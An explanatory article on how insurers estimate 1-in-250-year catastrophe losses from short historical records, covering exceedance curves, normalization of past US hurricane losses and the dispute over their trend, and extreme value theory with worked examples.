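# Estimating 1-in-250-year catastrophe losses from short historical records

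## What a 1-in-250-year loss is and why decades of data do not fix it

An insurer that covers buildings against storms, floods and earthquakes collects premiums every year but pays a large part of its claims in a few bad years. To decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, it has to estimate how bad a rare year could be. A common measure is the 1-in-250-year loss, the amount that losses have a 0.4% chance of exceeding in any one year. The rating agencies AM Best and S&P and the American risk-based capital rules use this level, according to the documentation of Aggregate, an open-source actuarial program. The European Union's Solvency 2 rules use a 1-in-200-year loss. Reliable records of storms and claims usually cover a few decades to about a century, so the insurer has to estimate a loss that probably doesn't appear in its own records.

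In April 2026, the catastrophe modeling firm Karen Clark & Company (KCC) estimated that a 1-in-100-year hurricane could cost insurers more than $100 billion in New York State and a 1-in-250-year hurricane about twice that, as Insurance Journal reported. By KCC's count, eleven hurricanes have affected the state since 1850. The costliest for insurers today would be a repeat of the Great New England Hurricane of 1938, at $20.5 billion in New York, followed by a repeat of Sandy (2012) at $13.2 billion, according to figures relayed in *Repeat of Great New England Hurricane would produce $20bn+ insured loss* (Musselwhite, 2026). KCC's estimates for the 1-in-100-year and 1-in-250-year hurricanes are about five and ten times the loss from a repeat of the costliest hurricane in the 176-year record.

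Most of the gap at the 100-year level comes from where the storm makes landfall. KCC's "100-year" label refers to the storm's strength. According to Artemis' *NYC 100-year hurricane insured losses could reach $100bn, says KCC*, it means a Category 3 hurricane (the middle of the five-step wind scale) with winds of 121 mph, the same as in 1938. The 1938 storm came ashore at Bellport, well out on Long Island, but the $100 billion figure assumes a landfall near Rockaway Beach in Queens, New York City, which is KCC's worst case for the state. In an earlier paper, summarised by Carrier Management (2025), KCC estimated the total insured loss from a Category 3 storm at more than $100 billion if it hit Queens or Long Beach, and at $40–50 billion for the likelier landfalls on the island's east end.

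The 1% probability applies to a much longer stretch of coast. According to Claims Journal (2013), KCC reasoned that because several major hurricanes struck the Northeast before 1900, it was reasonable to treat the 1938 storm as a 100-year event for the region, one that could make landfall anywhere on the shores of Long Island, Rhode Island or Massachusetts. If one in five such storms came close enough to the city to cost $100 billion (a made-up share, for illustration), storms of this kind would cause that loss with a probability of 0.2% a year, or once in 500 years. Weaker and stronger storms would add to that probability.

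A 100-year storm and a 100-year loss are different things. A rare Category 5 hurricane that skims the coast may cost less than a more common Category 3 that moves inland. *A Role for Characteristic Event Methodology in Catastrophe Risk Management* (Clark, 2012) describes how KCC moves one storm of fixed probability along the coast in ten-mile steps to get a range of losses. According to Canadian Underwriter (2014), KCC wrote that across dozens of real insurance portfolios, the largest loss from the 100-year storm typically differed a good deal from the 100-year loss. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) states that "there is no such thing as an n-year event". From here on, return periods refer to losses unless the text attaches them to a storm or a flood.

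### From events to a loss curve

A return period is the inverse of the annual probability that a loss will be exceeded. A 250-year loss therefore has a 0.4% chance of being exceeded in any year, whatever happened before. The average wait for a larger loss is 250 years, but such losses don't come at regular intervals. How often an insurer should expect one also depends on whether it counts losses from a single region and peril or from several. The Lloyd's guide compares each combination of region and peril to a hundred-sided die. Someone who rolls ten of them each year should expect a "1-in-100" result about every ten years.

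Insurers get their probabilities from catastrophe models, which combine hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is the physical event, such as the wind speed and surge depth at each address. Exposure is the property in its way; New York has nearly $9 trillion of insured property, $6 trillion of it in coastal counties. Vulnerability is the share of the property's value lost at a given intensity, expressed as a curve for each type of building. For one storm, the model multiplies value by damage share at every address, applies deductibles and policy limits, and adds up the results. It repeats this for every storm in an event set, a long list of simulated events, each with an annual rate. Sorting the losses from largest to smallest and accumulating the probabilities gives the exceedance probability curve, which shows the probability of exceeding each size of loss in a year. The tail is the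 end of the curve with rare, large losses, here those with return periods of about 100 years or more.

*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) contains an event set small enough to check by hand. It has five possible hurricanes.

| Hurricane | Annual probability | Loss (millions) | Probability of this loss or worse | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15 | 0.30% | 333 |
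| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8 | 0.90% | 111 |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5 | 1.99% | 50 |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3 | 4.93% | 20 |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1 | 8.73% | 11 |

The average annual loss, found by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results, is 278,000. The 250-year loss is somewhere between 8 and 15 million, thirty to fifty times the average. With only five storms, the curve jumps from one figure to the other. Real event sets contain many thousands of storms, but the Lloyd's guide warns that their curves still make large jumps far out in the tail.

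Return-period losses for separate perils also cannot be added together. In the guide's example, a set of California earthquakes has a 100-year loss of about 11,000 and a set of US hurricanes has a 100-year loss of about 12,500. An insurer exposed to both has a 100-year loss of about 13,500, much less than the sum, because the two perils rarely produce their worst losses in the same year.

### The Poisson formula

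Most models assume that events arrive as a Poisson process: they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ a year. Let F(l) be the distribution of loss per event, meaning the probability that a single event costs l or less. A fraction 1 − F(l) of events then costs more than l, and those events form a Poisson process of their own, with rate λ(1 − F(l)). The probability that a Poisson process with rate r produces nothing in a year is e^(−r). The probability of at least one event costing more than l is therefore

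EP(l) = 1 − exp[−λ(1 − F(l))].

In the table above, events costing 8 million or more have a combined rate of 0.9% a year, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.896%. The two numbers are almost the same because these events are so rare.

New York had eleven hurricanes in 176 years, so λ = 0.0625, or one every sixteen years. Setting EP(l) to 0.4% in the formula gives 1 − F(l) = 0.064, so about one New York hurricane in sixteen causes a loss larger than the 250-year hurricane loss. With only eleven hurricanes on record, the estimate depends on the part of F above the loss from the worst storm, where there are no data.

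Even the storm rate λ is uncertain. *What is the complete list of continental U.S. landfalling hurricanes?* (Landsea, 2019), from the US weather agency NOAA, lists fifteen hurricanes for New York between 1851 and 2018, against KCC's eleven. It includes storms that brought hurricane-force winds ashore even though their centres never came ashore as hurricanes. Fifteen storms in 168 years is about one every eleven years, and at that rate about one storm in twenty-two exceeds the 250-year loss.

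EP(l) concerns the largest single loss in a year. Modellers call this the occurrence curve, and it is the one that matters for most catastrophe reinsurance, which pays by the event. The aggregate curve gives the probability that the year's total loss exceeds a given amount, and matters for contracts that cover the whole year's losses. Years can rank differently by largest loss than by total loss. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* simulates ten years with ten losses each. Year 3 had the second-largest single loss (1,713, against 1,644 in year 9), but year 9 had the second-largest total (5,400, against 4,590 in year 3).

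For New York the two curves lie close together, because the state seldom has two hurricanes in one year. It did in 1954, when Carol struck in August and Edna in September. With fifteen storms in 168 years, a Poisson process would produce such a year about once in 270 years, so one occurrence is not surprising. Elsewhere, catastrophes can cluster more than a Poisson process allows, as a later section discusses. The two curves also converge in the far tail when the distribution of single losses is heavy enough, because one event then accounts for nearly all the losses in a very bad year.

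### What a quiet record can rule out

Suppose an insurer has 50 years of perfect records and the true probability of some event is 0.4% a year. The probability that the event never appears in those records is 0.996^50, or about 82%. In 100 years of records, the probability that it appears at least once is about 33%. The insurer would need about 750 years of records for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

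Counting events in a 100-year record always gives the wrong annual frequency for a 1-in-250-year loss, even if the record contains one. The true frequency is 0.4%, but a count over 100 years can only give a multiple of 1%. One event gives an estimate of 1%, two and a half times too high, and no events gives an estimate of zero.

A record with no events still gives some information about how likely the event is. If an event has annual probability p, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the annual probability after n years with no event. Fifty such years give a bound of 6%, so they cannot exclude an event that happens once every 17 years on average. Lowering the bound to 0.4%, or 1 in 250, would take 750 years with no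 event.

New York's record is long by the standards of the field, but the same arithmetic applies. KCC describes the region's 250-year hurricane as a borderline Category 3 to 4 storm. Landsea's list has no Category 4 strike on New York, or on any state north of North Carolina, in 168 years. The upper bound on the annual rate is therefore 3/168, so the record is consistent with a Category 4 as often as once in 56 years. Hardly anyone believes they are that common. KCC considers a Category 4 unlikely there because of the tracks storms follow, but the count of past strikes alone would not support that view.

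A single event also gives only a rough estimate of a rate. In 176 years, only the 1938 storm struck New York with winds of 121 mph or more. That record is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a return period anywhere from about 32 to about 7,000 years. KCC's choice of 100 years is well within that range, but so are 50 and 1,000. The firm based its case for 100 on storms before 1900 across the wider Northeast.

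Accurate hurricane records are even shorter for southeast Florida, which includes Miami and has a lot of valuable property. Landsea dates them only from about 1900, because observers could underestimate or miss small hurricanes before settlers filled the coast. A record of that length has about a 60% chance of containing no 250-year event.

When Hurricane Andrew struck South Florida in 1992, insurers learned that calculations based strictly on historical losses had been too low, according to a draft primer by the association of US insurance commissioners, NAIC (2024). Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California led actuaries to estimate severe losses with simulation models.

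### Two kinds of error

Simulation can generate any number of years, which makes it easy to confuse two sources of uncertainty. Record error comes from having observed few years, and only more evidence, or evidence of a different kind, reduces it. Simulation error comes from simulating a finite number of years and can be reduced with more computing.

In 10,000 simulated years, about 40 should have losses above the true 250-year loss. Another run with different random numbers might give 34 or 46, which would change the estimated loss. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) calls this uncertainty in a simulated percentile second-order uncertainty. With 100,000 years, the expected count is 400 and the typical deviation in the count falls from about 16% to 5%. Insurers do not see this variation in daily use because the firms that sell catastrophe models fix the event set in advance, so the same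 portfolio returns the same figure every time. Fixing the event set makes portfolios comparable but does not make the estimate more precise.

Simulating more years does not reduce the error that comes from a short record. Eleven hurricanes in 176 years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 9 years to one every 32, and a model that estimates λ from those eleven storms carries that uncertainty into every year it simulates. Uncertainty in F, which sets the sizes, adds to this. The section on synthetic hurricanes gives researchers' measurements of the combined effect on hurricane loss curves.

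Waiting for more data is slow, and using older records requires assuming stationarity, meaning that the process producing events has not changed over the period. Bounding an annual rate at 0.4% would take 750 years without an event, a record going back to the 1270s. KCC holds that warming seas are already making hurricanes stronger, so older records are less certain to describe next year's storms.

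Each of the following sections adds a different kind of evidence to the short record, starting with the losses insurers have already paid.

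## Past losses restated at today's values

The Great Miami Hurricane of 1926 caused about $105 million of damage in the dollars of its time. Hurricane Alicia, a weaker storm that hit Texas in 1983, caused $3 billion, almost thirty times as much. Ranking the two by recorded loss is misleading because prices were much lower in 1926 and Miami-Dade County had about 100,000 residents, compared with about 2.7 million in 2017. Weinkle et al. (2018) estimated that the 1926 hurricane would cause $236 billion of damage if it struck in 2018, more than two thousand times the recorded figure.

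Normalization means estimating what a past event would cost if it hit today's property. This requires more than correcting for inflation. Adjusted only for general inflation, the insured loss from Hurricane Andrew (1992) was $22 billion in 2012 dollars. Artemis' *28 historical hurricanes would cause $10 billion+ in insured losses today* reports that KCC's estimate was $50 billion, because Florida had more and larger buildings by then and construction costs had risen faster than other prices.

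NOAA adjusts the costs in its list of US billion-dollar weather disasters only for consumer price inflation. The list had 403 events from 1980 to 2024, with a combined cost above $2.9 trillion, according to NOAA's *2024: An active year of U.S. billion-dollar weather and climate disasters* (2025). As towns grow, more storms of the same strength cause at least a billion dollars in damage, so a rising count does not by itself mean worse weather.

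### The formula

Roger Pielke Jr. and Chris Landsea published the standard method in 1998. It multiplies the recorded loss by three factors:

loss today = recorded loss × inflation × real wealth per person × population ratio.

Inflation is the rise in prices since the storm. Real wealth per person is the growth, after inflation, in the national stock of buildings, equipment and durable goods per head. The population ratio is the current population of the counties the storm hit divided by their population at the time.

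In 2001, Douglas Collins and Stephen Lowe proposed a variant that counts housing units instead of people, because property in many coastal places has grown faster than population. *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States* (Muller, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) applies both versions to Hurricane Alicia. National wealth grew by a factor of 7.40 between 1983 and 2022. Dividing by the rise in prices (2.48) gives real growth of 2.98, and dividing again by US population growth (1.44) gives real growth per person of 2.07. Alicia's strongest winds covered two coastal counties, Brazoria and Galveston, whose combined population grew from about 397,000 to about 745,000, a factor of 1.87.

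| | Population version | Housing version |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded loss, 1983 | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Inflation | × 2.48 | × 2.48 |
| Real wealth per person or per housing unit | × 2.07 | × 1.89 |
| Growth in the two counties | × 1.87 | × 2.05 |
| Loss at 2022 values | $28.8 billion | $28.8 billion |

Inflation cancels out of this calculation because the wealth factor already divides by it. The calculation reduces to the growth of national wealth in current dollars (7.40) times the growth of the two counties relative to the country (1.87 / 1.44, or 1.30). The choice of price index therefore affects only how the researcher splits the increase between prices and wealth, not the total.

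The two versions give different results when local housing has grown at an unusual pace. Hurricane Frederic caused $2.3 billion of damage on the Gulf Coast in 1979. Weinkle et al. restated this as $15.8 billion using population and $18.6 billion using housing units. Their factors imply that housing units per resident rose by about 33% in the counties Frederic hit and about 13% nationally, which accounts for the whole gap.

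### US hurricanes since 1900

Weinkle et al. applied both versions to the 197 hurricanes that struck the continental United States from 1900 to 2017. They found no loss estimate for 37 of them, mostly weak storms before 1950, and assigned each the median normalized loss of hurricanes of the same category that had struck similarly populated areas. The total came to about $2 trillion, or $16.7 billion a year on average. A fifth to a quarter of the years had no loss, and 1926 alone had $244 billion.

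Muller and colleagues later extended the record to 2022 and changed how they chose the counties, counting only coastal ones within the storm's radius of maximum wind, the distance from its centre to its strongest winds. The table compares the housing-unit results for some of the costliest storms. If nothing else had changed, four more years of inflation and growth would have raised every figure in the right-hand column.

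| Hurricane | Weinkle et al., 2018 values ($ billions) | Muller and colleagues, 2022 values ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Great Miami, 1926 | 208 | 178 |
| Galveston, 1900 | 130 | 53 |
| Katrina, 2005 | 119 | 234 |
| Andrew, 1992 | 104 | 125 |
| Galveston, 1915 | 102 | 138 |
| Harvey, 2017 | 62 | 161 |
| Lake Okeechobee, 1928 | 51 | 129 |

Katrina's restated loss almost doubled even though the counties it hit have lost people and housing since 2005. Most of the increase comes from starting with NOAA's current loss estimate of $125 billion instead of $82.2 billion. The 1900 Galveston hurricane fell from second place to nineteenth. Its radius of maximum wind covered only Brazoria and Galveston counties. The 1915 hurricane followed a similar track, but its radius of maximum wind also reached fast-growing Harris County, home to Houston. Muller and colleagues also point out that the recorded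 loss for 1900 covered only Galveston Island.

These storms matter most for the tail, and for several of them, two careful teams using the same formula produced loss estimates that differ by a factor of two or more.

### The dispute over a trend

If hurricanes have become more destructive, old storms are a poor guide to how often large losses occur now. Weinkle et al. found no significant trend in normalized losses since 1900. They compared this with the weather record, which shows no significant trend in the number of hurricanes making landfall or in the number of intense ones. The two records agree, as they should if normalization removes the effect of a growing society and leaves only the effect of the storms. They could also agree because errors in opposite directions cancel out, which the researchers considered likelier than no errors at all.

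Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen (2019), in *Normalized US hurricane damage estimates using area of total destruction, 1900−2018*, converted each loss into the area that the storm would have had to destroy completely to cause it. A hypothetical storm that did $10 billion of damage where property was worth $100 million per square kilometre would have an area of total destruction of 100 square kilometres. Katrina and Harvey each exceeded 5,000 square kilometres, according to Popular Science's *Hurricanes really are becoming more destructive*. The frequency of the most damaging hurricanes rose at a rate of 330% per century, an increase the team attributed mainly to global warming, according to a summary by Climate Signals.

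The disagreement seems to come mostly from the loss data and from what each team tested for, although the new unit gets the attention. Grinsted and colleagues took their losses from an online dataset published by ICAT, an insurance company. Pielke (2024), in *Do Not Use the ICAT Hurricane Loss “Dataset”*, argued that ICAT had altered a dataset he and his colleagues had published, and that journals should retract papers that rely on the ICAT version. In an online comment, Pielke explained that the ICAT series switches to NOAA's estimates in 1980. He calculated that this inflates losses after 1980 by about 33% on average relative to those before 1940.

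NOAA's estimates are higher partly because they try to capture uninsured damage. NOAA divides insured losses by the share of property with insurance, as Smith and Matthews (2015) describe in *Quantifying Uncertainty and Variable Sensitivity*. They assumed a share of 25–50% for flood insurance in coastal states, so each dollar of flood claims there becomes two to four dollars of damage. Journal reviewers had rejected Pielke's objection when he raised it in 2019. One of them called NOAA's figures much more accurate for economic effects but harder to compare with older ones. Pielke replied that this was why nobody should join the two series. He has a point, at least for measuring a trend, because a change of definition partway through a series can look like a change in the storms.

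Whether a trend is statistically significant also depends on the test. Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2024), in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, kept the conventional normalization but used the ICAT data, and found that normalized damage grew by about 1% a year, more than tripling over the period. After Pielke objected to the data again in 2025, *Reply to Pielke (2025)* repeated the analysis with the figures of Weinkle et al. Growth fell to 0.6% a year and was no longer statistically significant, but the increase in the number of the most damaging storms remained significant.

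Growth of 0.6% a year would double losses over 118 years. A century of hurricane losses can be too variable for even a doubling to pass a significance test, because the largest storms are few and the Atlantic swings between warm and cool phases that last decades. The trend also depends on the starting year, since losses were low in the 1970s and 1980s and a trend that starts then will usually rise. Muller and colleagues chose not to fit a trend line because no single agency has estimated hurricane damage over the whole period. Mooney, Muller and colleagues (2026) extended the series to 2023 in *Normalized Continental US Tropical Cyclone Damage Estimates From 1900–2023*.

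Willoughby and colleagues found that the most damaging storms have struck four times as often in this century as in the last, and twice as often as in the last century's warm phases. If that reflects a lasting change, an insurer that averages over the whole record will underestimate how often such storms strike now.

### What normalization misses

The formula treats a house in 2022 as if it were as easy to damage as a house in 1926. Florida now has some of the strictest building codes in the United States, so a repeat of the 1926 storm would probably do less damage per house than the formula implies. Ryan Crompton of Risk Frontiers developed a version for Australia that allows for changes in construction, and Muller and colleagues are working on one for the United States.

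Flood defences cause a similar problem. The failure of flood walls and levees in New Orleans was a major cause of Katrina's losses, and normalization assumes the same failure would happen today, although it was only one of many outcomes the storm could have produced. In 2020, the reinsurer Swiss Re ran a storm like Katrina through its catastrophe model with that year's property and the rebuilt defences, and estimated that damage could exceed $175 billion. Muller and colleagues calculated $234 billion for 2022. They attribute the gap to price and wealth growth over the two years and to the fact that Swiss Re's model allows for the defences holding.

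Other errors push the estimate down. Early damage reports mixed Red Cross, insurance and newspaper figures, and some omitted whole areas, as in Galveston. Builders also raise their prices when a disaster leaves them with more work than they can handle. In Florida this added about 5% to costs after Hurricane Irma in 2017. The effect would probably be larger if storms that struck when far fewer people lived on the coast happened again today.

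County averages don't show where people live within a county. If most new homes went up on the beachfront, the county's growth understates the growth of property in the path of a storm surge. Hurricanes Charley (2004) and Ian (2022) followed similar tracks in southwest Florida, but Charley's narrow core missed the more built-up parts of Lee County that Ian's wider one hit. Charley's normalized loss is $49 billion and Ian's is $113 billion. Harvey did most of its damage through rain, away from the counties where it came ashore, so growth in the landfall counties is a poor guide to what a repeat would cost.

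Normalized losses also include all direct damage, but insurers pay only part of it. Smith and Matthews estimated that insurance covers 80–90% of wind damage to homes, and they assumed 25–50% for coastal flooding. Two storms with equal total damage can therefore cost insurers very different amounts. KCC estimated insured losses directly by combining old loss records with wind fields and current property values. It put a repeat of the 1947 Fort Lauderdale hurricane at $50 billion in 2012. Weinkle et al. put the total damage from the same storm, insured and uninsured, at $24 billion in 2018. An insured loss cannot exceed the total, so at least one of these figures is far too high or too low.

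### Checking a catastrophe model

Artemis reported that KCC produced its estimates partly so that insurers could benchmark their models' output. To do this, a modeller reads the annual probability of exceeding a given loss off the model's aggregate curve and compares it with the share of past years in which normalized losses exceeded that amount. The table uses the population-based results of Weinkle et al. for 118 years. The last column gives the range of true return periods compatible with the count at the 95% level, if years are independent.

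| Annual US hurricane damage above | Years out of 118 | Return period from the count (years) | Compatible range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 36 | 3 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| $50 billion | 12 | 10 | 6 to 19 |
| $100 billion | 5 | 24 | 10 to 70 |
| $200 billion | 1 | 118 | 22 to 4,700 |

A model that produced a $10 billion year only once in ten years would be inconsistent with the record. At $100 billion, models that produced such a year once in 15 years or once in 60 would both be consistent with it. At $200 billion, where the record has only one year, almost any model is. Estimating rarer losses requires fitting a distribution to the largest losses, which the next section covers. The ranges in the table account only for the small number of years, not for errors in the normalized losses.

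Another common check compares a model's average with recent experience. The data and modeling company Verisk (2026) estimated in September 2026 that natural catastrophes cost insurers an average of $171 billion a year worldwide. It put the 100-year aggregate loss at $477 billion and the 250-year loss at $606 billion. Industry estimates of insured losses in 2025 range from $107 billion to $129 billion, well below Verisk's average, although 2025 was the sixth year in a row above $100 billion.

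Most years' losses fall below the average because a few very bad years pull it up. Past losses also need to be restated at today's values before they can be compared with that average. Verisk estimates that the value of property in the countries it models has grown by about 7% a year since 2021, so a $100 billion loss in 2021 corresponds to about $140 billion at 2026 values.

Splitting the comparison by peril makes it more informative. Tropical cyclones make up 27% of Verisk's average and earthquakes 10%, together about $63 billion. In 2025 no hurricane made landfall in the United States, and the Myanmar earthquake cost insurers less than $100 million. Without those two perils, Verisk's average is about $108 billion, close to the low end of the 2025 estimates. The match is rough, since 2025 also had record wildfires and Verisk's cyclone figure includes storms outside the United States. It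 still gives some support to the model's average for thunderstorms and other frequent perils, but it doesn't test the hurricane and earthquake parts, which dominate the far tail.

Even if a model's average annual loss matched the historical average exactly, its estimates of extreme losses could still be wrong. The worst 1% of years contribute little to the average. If they cost $600 billion each, about Verisk's 250-year loss, they would add $6 billion a year. Doubling the loss in those years would raise the average from $171 billion to $177 billion. That increase is smaller than both the $19 billion rise in Verisk's average between its 2025 and 2026 reports and the $22 billion difference between published estimates of the 2025 loss.

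## Extreme value theory: extrapolating from the largest observations

US hurricane damage has exceeded $200 billion in only one year on record, so an analyst estimating a rarer loss has to extend a curve past the last data point. Curves that agree closely over the data can differ enormously beyond it. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, narrows the choice by showing that, under certain conditions, the largest values of almost any random quantity follow one family of curves, whatever the distribution of its ordinary values. An analyst can then fit that family to the largest losses alone, since small losses carry little information about disasters.

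### Two limit theorems

One theorem concerns block maxima, the largest value in each block of equal length, such as the worst loss of each year. With F(x) again the probability that a single event costs x or less, the largest of n independent events in a block costs x or less with probability F(x)^n. As n grows, this distribution shifts towards larger losses, so statisticians recentre and rescale it. If the rescaled distribution settles on a fixed form at all, that form must be a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

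G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ sets the location, σ the spread, and the shape parameter ξ how heavy the tail is.

The largest loss of a century is also the largest of its ten decade maxima, so a distribution that describes the maxima of very long blocks must keep its form when we take maxima of it again. Statisticians call this property max-stability, and only the GEV family has it. Most distributions are not max-stable, but the distribution of their maxima converges to a max-stable one as the blocks get longer, as Raschke (2022) explains in *About the return period of a catastrophe*.

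The other theorem, which dates from the 1970s, concerns exceedances, meaning all the losses above a high threshold u. As the threshold rises, the distribution of those losses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(loss > x, given loss > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

*Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019) notes that the two distributions have the same ξ, which stays the same as the threshold rises while σ changes. If ξ is negative, the largest possible loss is u − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−(x−u)/σ), and rare losses grow slowly with the return period. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and far out in the tail, doubling the return period multiplies the loss by 2^ξ, an increase of 23% for ξ = 0.3 and 52% for ξ = 0.6. At ξ = 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, so no premium would be high enough to cover it.

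For catastrophe losses, the threshold method usually suits the data better than the block method. It uses every large event, including two in the same year, and works even when some years had none. The block method relies on a theorem about the largest of very many events, but fewer than two hurricanes a year strike the continental United States on average, so a year's worst hurricane is usually the largest of only one or two.

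### What the theorems require

Both theorems, in their basic form, assume independent events. Weak dependence does little harm, but a river that stays in flood for a week produces seven high daily readings from one flood, and counting them separately overstates the evidence. Analysts usually group neighbouring peaks and keep the highest in each group. *Challenges estimating the return period of extreme floods for reinsurance applications* (Raven, Busby and Liu, 2013) lists this grouping, the choice between GPD and GEV, and the choice of threshold among the decisions that affect a flood's estimated return period.

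The theorems also assume stationarity, and they hold only in the limit of long blocks or high thresholds. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, give several reasons weather data may not meet these conditions. Seasons change the distribution within a year, climate trends and slow natural swings change it between years, and a year may contain too few independent events for the distribution of its maximum to be close to the limiting one.

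### A 250-year loss for three tail shapes

Suppose losses exceed the threshold u at an average rate of λ a year. The rate of losses above some larger amount x is λ times the GPD probability above. Setting that rate to 1/T and solving for x gives the T-year return level:

x_T = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1],

which becomes u + σ ln(λT) when ξ = 0. Take an insurer with a threshold of $1 billion, σ = $1 billion and one exceedance every two years (λ = 0.5). For T = 250, λT is 125. If ξ = 0.3, then 125^0.3 is 4.26, and the 250-year loss is 1 + 3.26/0.3, or about $11.9 billion. The table shows the result for other shapes and return periods.

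| Return period (years) | Loss if ξ = 0 ($ billions) | Loss if ξ = 0.3 ($ billions) | Loss if ξ = 0.6 ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| 250 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 29.5 |

At ten years the three columns differ by about $1 billion. At 250 years the highest figure is five times the lowest, although u, σ and λ are the same in all three.

Fifty years of records would give this insurer about 25 exceedances. With k exceedances, the standard error of the estimated ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.26 when ξ = 0.3. A 95% interval then runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so fifty years of data cannot distinguish between the three columns. With σ held at $1 billion, the ends of the interval correspond to 250-year losses of about $4 billion and $61 billion. In practice, errors in σ and ξ tend to go in opposite directions, which narrows the range somewhat.

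Estimates of the shape parameter ξ improve slowly as the record lengthens. Distinguishing ξ = 0.3 from ξ = 0 at the usual 95% level would take about 72 exceedances, or 144 years of records. Estimating ξ to within ±0.1 would take about 650 exceedances, or 1,300 years. Analysts therefore try to borrow data, for example by pooling many sites to estimate ξ more precisely, which is the subject of the next section.

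### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold gives more exceedances but is further from the limit in which the theorem holds. If it includes hundreds of small hailstorm claims, these will largely determine the estimate of ξ, even though they may be a poor guide to the size of hurricane losses, and the estimate will be precise but biased. A higher threshold reduces the bias but leaves fewer data. If the insurer above raised its threshold from $1 billion to $3 billion and the true ξ were 0.3, it would expect about 5 exceedances in fifty years instead of 25, and the standard error of ξ would rise from 0.26 to 0.57.

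Because ξ should stop changing once the threshold is high enough, analysts usually estimate it at many thresholds and look for a range where the estimates are stable. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025) did this in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* for losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the 27 European Union countries from 1980 to 2023. They fitted the GPD to between 10 and 200 of the largest daily losses and chose the top 118, about 5% of the total, which put the threshold at €1.34 billion. A stable range is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their data and would give similar estimates anyway.

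*Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan, 2015) compares thresholds for ocean storm data by how well the fitted models predict observations left out of the fit. This is more formal than choosing a threshold by eye, but it can only test predictions against extremes in the record.

### Why best-fit curves give losses that are too low

The simplest way to use a fitted distribution is to put the best estimates of σ and ξ into the return-level formula as if they were exact. Losses then exceed the stated 250-year level more often than once in 250 years, even when the estimates are about right on average.

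Errors in estimating ξ make losses exceed the estimated 250-year loss more often, on average, than intended. Suppose the true ξ is 0.3, which makes the true 250-year loss $11.9 billion. Two insurers have different fifty-year records. One estimates ξ = 0 and prepares for a loss of $5.8 billion, while the other estimates ξ = 0.6 and prepares for $29.5 billion. Losses exceed $5.8 billion about once in 40 years and $29.5 billion about once in 3,700 years, so the two annual probabilities average 1.3%, more than three times the intended 0.4%. The overestimate doesn't offset the underestimate because it can lower the probability of an exceedance by at most 0.4 percentage points, while an underestimate can raise it by much more.

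Jewson and colleagues measured the size of this effect by simulation. They generated 5,000 records of 50 annual values each from a GEV distribution with ξ = −0.25. They fitted a GEV to each record by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. They then computed how often the true distribution exceeds each fitted level. On average, values exceeded the fitted 200-year level 2.24 times as often as they should, or once in 89 years, and the fitted 100-year level once in 59 years. These errors arose even though the fitted model had the correct form.

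The bias appears even when the analyst knows the shape. If ξ = 0, only σ has to be estimated, and its estimate is the average excess over the threshold. A new loss above the threshold then exceeds the fitted level for probability p with an actual probability of (1 + ln(1/p)/k)^(−k). For the insurer above, p is 1/125 and k is 25, which gives 1.21% instead of 0.8%, so its estimated 250-year loss of $5.8 billion is a 165-year loss. With ten observations and p = 1%, the formula gives 2.3%, matching a short simulation in Jewson's *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025).

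### Averaging over the uncertainty

A predictive distribution deals with this bias by averaging over all plausible parameter values. The analyst calculates the probability of exceeding a chosen loss for each pair of σ and ξ, weights it by how plausible the pair is given the data, and adds up the results. The 250-year loss is the amount whose averaged probability of being exceeded is 0.4% a year.

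If the three shapes in the table were equally plausible, averaging their exceedance probabilities would give a 250-year loss of about $16.4 billion, compared with $11.9 billion for the middle shape alone. Almost 90% of the averaged probability at that level comes from ξ = 0.6, so the heaviest tail consistent with the data largely determines the estimate. An insurer with a short record ends up with a higher figure than one with a long record and the same best estimate, because its data rule out fewer heavy tails.

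In the exponential case, the averaging gives an exact predictive level of u + s(p^(−1/k) − 1), where s is the sum of the k excesses. With 25 excesses averaging $1 billion, the level is $6.3 billion instead of $5.8 billion. A new loss above u exceeds the predictive level with probability exactly p.

The weights come from Bayes' rule, which combines the data with a prior distribution describing how plausible each parameter value was beforehand. The choice of prior matters when data are few. The catastrophe modelling firm RMS, in *Objective and Subjective Probabilities in Natural Hazard Risk Assessment*, prefers priors that follow fixed rules, so that a modeller cannot adjust the prior to change the result without clear justification. Jewson and colleagues choose priors that make the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, and call them calibrating priors. For distributions where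 a change of location or scale turns any member into any other, such as the normal, theory supplies a prior that removes the bias entirely. Changing the location or scale does not alter ξ, so the theory does not cover the GEV and GPD, and Jewson and colleagues found a good prior for these by trial and error. That prior treats all values of ξ as equally likely.

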